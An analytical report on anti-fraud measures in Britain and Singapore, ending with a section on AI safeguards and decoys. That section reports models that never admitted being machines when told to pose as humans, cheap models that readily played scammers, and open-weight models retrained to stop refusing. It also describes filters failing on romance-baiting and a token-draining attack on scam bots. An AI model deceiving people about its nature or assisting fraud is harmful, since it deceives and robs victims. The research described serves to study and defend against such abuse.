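A bank can also hold a suspicious payment for a while, which gives the victim time to have doubts or to mention the payment to somebody who does. The delay also addresses a problem in South Korea, where criminals often withdraw the money before a bank can freeze the account, according to *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026). British banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for repayment.

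Whether delaying payments helps depends on how soon victims realise they have been defrauded. Suppose offenders empty a mule account within an hour, half the victims realise within a day, and the other half take three months. Freezing the account after a report would save nothing. A 24-hour hold could save up to half the money, but extending it to a week would save hardly any more. Holding every payment would also be very unpopular. If one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, a bank would delay 9,999 legitimate ones for each fraud, including deposits on flats and emergency loans to relatives.

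Banks therefore delay only the payments their software considers risky. Frontier Economics found that banks added delays and questions mainly for cryptocurrency purchases, international transfers and customers who seemed vulnerable. It found no clear sign that people had started using bank transfers less. One firm introduced holds together with new fraud-detection models and clearer warnings, and its losses were about half its own forecast, but nobody has separated the effect of the holds from that of the other changes.

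### Police orders that restrict a victim's account

Singapore has a law to protect victims who insist on paying even after the bank and the police have told them about the fraud. Under the Protection from Scams Act, police can order banks to restrict a person's accounts and credit if they reasonably believe the person is about to send money to a scammer, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). An order lasts 30 days, and police can renew it up to five times. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that a minister defended the law by citing the case of a 64-year-old woman who had given S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

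A restriction order doesn't depend on the victim's judgement, so a persuasive fraudster can't talk the victim out of it. But police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, seven and a half months after the Protection from Scams Act took effect (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, 2026). Police recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026, so the orders can't have had much effect on the national total.

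Orders also heavily burden the people they protect. Ten of the 12 had to ask the police to let them use their own money for daily expenses, and the police agreed each time. A spending limit would be less intrusive, but banks said it would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritise it.

Two of the orders ended because they had reached the legal maximum of about six months. The ministry gave no indication that those two people had stopped believing the fraudster. At the earlier rough estimate of 35 cents to $3.50 a week, software could keep up a friendship for six months for between $9 and $91, so waiting would easily be worthwhile for the fraudster if the victim still had S$400,000.

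Fraudsters in Singapore also get round checks on transfers by having victims deposit cash at machines or hand over cash and valuables in person. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes this as a continuing trend among victims who think they are dealing with government officials. This is worse for the victim than a bank transfer because no bank can recall the money, but the offender needs a courier to collect it.

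### Text messages, phone calls and SIM cards

A text message can display a name, such as a bank's, instead of a number. A fraudster can often choose any name if there is no registry of sender names, and the phone may then show the fake message in the same thread as the bank's real ones. With a registry, phone companies accept a name only from the organisation that registered it, and block or label other messages that display a name. Legitimate businesses have to register, or their messages may be labelled as likely scams.

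Singapore's telecoms regulator reported a 64% fall in text-message scams between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, while its registry was still voluntary. The fall probably overstates the registry's effect, because the starting quarter included a wave of fake texts in the name of the bank OCBC, and banks stopped putting links in their texts soon afterwards. Offenders also get around the registry, which covers only ordinary texts, by sending messages over the internet. Singapore's police describe fake courier messages that arrive through Apple's iMessage from random email addresses or foreign numbers.

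Phone companies can use similar checks against callers who falsify the number on the victim's screen. They can block a call that arrives from abroad but displays a domestic number, unless it comes from a customer who is travelling. American phone companies also attach digital signatures to calls to vouch for the caller's right to use the number. These checks prevent some impersonation, but a fraudster who calls from their own number passes them.

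Another defence helps people recognise genuine calls. Large banks in Singapore now send a notification through their app when they ring a customer, and the police plan to test a single number prefix for their calls. A scammer using a cloned voice can't make the notification appear, even if the voice sounds exactly like a bank employee's. This works only if customers notice that the notification is missing, which may be difficult when a frightening caller is telling them to hurry.

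Limits on SIM cards make real phone numbers scarcer. Since February 2026, Singapore has limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards across all phone companies, which few honest people will reach. Police disrupted 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in the first half of the year. If these had all been postpaid lines, offenders would have needed at least 4,750 people to register them under the limit. The actual obstacle is smaller because offenders can also use foreign and prepaid numbers.

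### Phone farms

Platforms also try to limit how many accounts one device can open. Offenders respond with phone farms, collections of physical phones or rented virtual ones that one person controls from a computer. The platform sees each phone as a different customer. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Human Security bought a phone farm kit and took it apart. Ordinary online marketplaces sold the hardware, some of it built from salvaged phone parts. Rented virtual phones could change their model and other identifying details on demand. AI wrote the automation scripts and held the conversations.

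The company estimated the cost of the phone farm at $2,790 a month. To cover that, the operator would have to cheat 80 people out of $35 each, or two people out of $2,000 each. So a phone farm is affordable for a romance-baiting group but would be a serious expense for someone running small marketplace frauds.

Such a phone farm supplies devices, but its operator still has to obtain phone numbers, identities for verified profiles and bank accounts. The farm can defeat a limit of three accounts per phone, but not a limit of ten phone lines per person. Human Security, which sells protection against automated fraud, therefore goes too far in claiming that a farm like this replaces a compound full of workers with "a subscription and a prompt". Its article gives no figures for what any farm has earned.

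### What platforms have to do

About two-thirds of Britain's authorised payment frauds begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). These companies pay nothing under the repayment rule. Some people Frontier Economics interviewed thought the rule left out the businesses best placed to prevent fraud. So far the Payment Systems Regulator is relying on publicity, and has promised to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

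Singapore regulates platforms more directly. It has ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation, issued codes of practice for shopping, messaging and social media services, and proposed fines of up to S$10 million for companies that don't comply. Scam cases on the regulated services fell by 14.1% in the first half of 2026, which the police say shows the value of such measures. But scam cases overall fell by 14.4%, so cases elsewhere fell at least as fast. Cases on Carousell, a regulated marketplace, rose by 17%. The strictest codes came into force only in August, and their effect isn't yet known.

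Advertisements need separate attention because they bring victims to the offender. Singapore's police describe investment advertisements in the names of a university and a trading company, which led people into chat groups. There, some fraudsters posed as mentors and others as members who had profited from the advice. Software could play all of these roles. Requiring advertisers to prove their identity would add a cost, but the offender would pay it once per advertisement and could spread it over thousands of viewers. An offender who approaches victims one at a time might get only a few hundred conversations from the same $70 identity.

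### Logins that victims can't give away

People can read a password or one-time code to a caller or type it into a fake website. A passkey prevents this by using a secret key that the user never sees. The user's phone or computer stores the key and uses it to answer a mathematical challenge from the website, after the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or device code. The device ties each key to one web address, so a fake site at another address can't get an answer that works on the real one.

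The quality of the message therefore doesn't matter at this step. A perfect imitation of a bank's email can still bring someone to a fake site, but the passkey won't work there. A 2019 study by Google and two American universities found that codes sent by text stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of attacks on selected individuals. Security keys, small devices that work on the same principle as passkeys, stopped every attack of both kinds. The difference was larger for targeted attacks, which take less work with AI.

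Singapore introduced passkeys for Singpass, its national digital login, in July 2026, too late to have contributed to the fall in scams in the first half of the year. Users have to choose the passkey option when they log in, and older methods remain available, so a fraudster can try to persuade people to use one of those. Removing the older methods would prevent this but could lock out people who lose their phone or don't have a suitable one.

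Passkeys stop other people from logging in to an account, but they don't stop the owner from paying a scammer. In the first half of 2026, victims made the payment themselves in 80.8% of Singapore's reported scams. Perfect login security on every account could therefore have prevented fewer than one in five of those scams.

### What AI companies can block

AI companies can train models to refuse fraudulent requests, run filters over conversations and close the accounts of people who misuse their services. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers can add to their own products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They couldn't ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had a language model write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days, and had experts check 40% of them. They also generated tax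 scams, shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a whole conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers reviewed the flagged romance-baiting messages and judged every flag to be a mistake, so they put the detection rate at zero. In one case, the filter had mistaken a joke about the other person's awkwardness for harassment. Length alone could explain why the OpenAI filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues but only 0.4% of ordinary chats, so the gap doesn't show that the filter is useful. Each romance-baiting dialogue had between 210 and 350 messages, and a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless message in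 1,300 would flag about 19% of conversations that long.

Llama Guard did well on tax scams because those conversations contained urgent threats and demands for money. OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, so they missed even the obvious scams. In the early weeks of romance-baiting, the fraudster asks about the victim's day and says something kind. The harm comes from a false identity and a later request for money, and a filter that reads one message at a time cannot detect either. In a scam compound, a senior colleague makes that request, possibly without using the AI service.

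Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows a conversation over many days and looks for sudden intimacy followed by talk of investment. This would probably catch more fraud, but it would flag many innocent people. Suppose a service hosts ten million long, friendly conversations and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. A detector that caught 90% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 900 fraudulent conversations and 100,000 innocent ones. Examining whole accounts instead of single conversations might work better, since few honest users keep up 50 friendships at once under the same invented name.

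A model could also protect people by revealing that it is a machine. The researchers instructed three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to pose as a person, and asked each one five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. None of the 300 answers revealed that it came from a machine. All three models are now old, and the researchers reported the problem to the companies in August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

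When an AI company bans an account that serves thousands of people, like the one behind the romance chatbot that Anthropic described, it affects all of them at once. Banning one fraudster's account does much less, unless it happens quickly. In an invented example, if a replacement account costs $20 and lasts for 1,000 chats, bans add two cents to the cost of each chat. If it lasts for only 20 chats, bans add a dollar per chat, and an offender who takes $35 from each victim needs one person in 35 to pay just to cover the cost of replacement accounts.

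Refusals seem to deter some people. Hughes and colleagues took the forum trade in fake nude pictures as a sign of this, and the fake offers of AI accounts suggest that some forum users wanted access enough for scammers to target them. Most of these people have little money or patience, so a refusal may be enough to make them give up.

A better-organised group can use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it. On the group's own computers, no company can read the conversations or close the account, and the group can retrain the model to stop refusing. Retraining may be unnecessary, since several cheap models in Squire's marketplace test took the fraudulent role without being tricked into it. Safeguards at AI companies are therefore more likely to reduce the number of casual offenders than the output of a scam compound.

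### Wasting a scammer's time

For years, volunteers have posed as victims to keep scammers busy. This works well against human scammers because they can't talk to anyone else while they are talking to a decoy. Some technical-support fraudsters, for example, asked for about $290 after a 17-minute pitch. If one pitch in ten succeeded, a fraudster who spent an hour with a decoy would miss three pitches and lose about $87 in expected income.

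Software can talk to a decoy and to real victims at the same time, so the offender loses only the price of the extra computing. At the 2024 cost of the automated calls that Figueiredo and colleagues tested, an hour on the phone would cost about $13. Twenty text replies at a quarter of a cent each would cost five cents. Defenders can also run decoys on software, so they can afford far more of them than before, but each one does far less damage to the offender.

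*Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes making each decoy conversation more expensive for the scammer. The system sends a suspected scam bot harmless but endless work, such as a hard mathematics problem that the bot must keep checking and rewriting. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Over 50 rounds, the most expensive version used 1.33 million tokens, which the paper describes as 2,487 times the baseline.

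That baseline was a single reply. A simple request to keep going, repeated for 50 rounds, used 1.31 million tokens, more than either of the other two versions of the system. It kept one graphics card busy for 98 minutes. If the card drew 450 watts and electricity cost 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power would cost about 15 cents. The offender would lose more if the card was already fully occupied with victims, because the decoy would then displace some of them, as it does with a human worker.

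Offenders could also defend themselves easily. The model used most of its tokens late in the conversation, when it had to reread a long history each time. After five rounds it had used only about 7,000 tokens, 0.5% of the final total, so a limit of five off-topic replies would prevent nearly all the damage. The experiment didn't involve a working scam bot, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any reduction in successful scams. Defenders also have to be sure of the target, or they may send the endless work to a company's customer-service bot.

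Decoys may be more useful for finding out where the money goes. Satyam and colleagues modelled an automated scammer and simulated what happens as decoys become more common. The scammer starts with an estimate of how many of its contacts are decoys and revises it after every reply. It reveals a mule account only late in the conversation, once it is fairly confident that the victim is real.

| Decoys among contacts | Decoys that learn of an account | Accounts exposed per 100 contacts |
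|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.4% | 2 |
| 30% | 22.9% | 7 |
| 80% | 3.5% | 3 |

The last column is the product of the other two. When there are only a few decoys, each collects a lot of information, but there are too few to expose many accounts. When decoys are very common, the scammer becomes suspicious enough to drop most conversations early, which helps potential victims but produces little information.

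Scamming became unprofitable in the simulation once decoys made up somewhere between 55% and 60% of contacts. Defenders would therefore need at least 1.2 million convincing decoys for every million real people a scammer contacted. Even that may be too few, because the simulation sets the scammer's cost for each exchange with a decoy at a twentieth of what a paying victim brings in. That would be $100 in a $2,000 fraud, while a text reply from a language model costs a fraction of a cent. Satyam and colleagues warn that such thresholds describe their model and aren't forecasts.

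The information is worth collecting even with far fewer decoys. If a mule account would normally receive 20 payments before the bank closed it on a victim's report, a decoy that exposed the account after the second payment could prevent the other 18. The decoy's operator would have to reach the right bank, and the bank would have to accept a report from someone who had lost no money.
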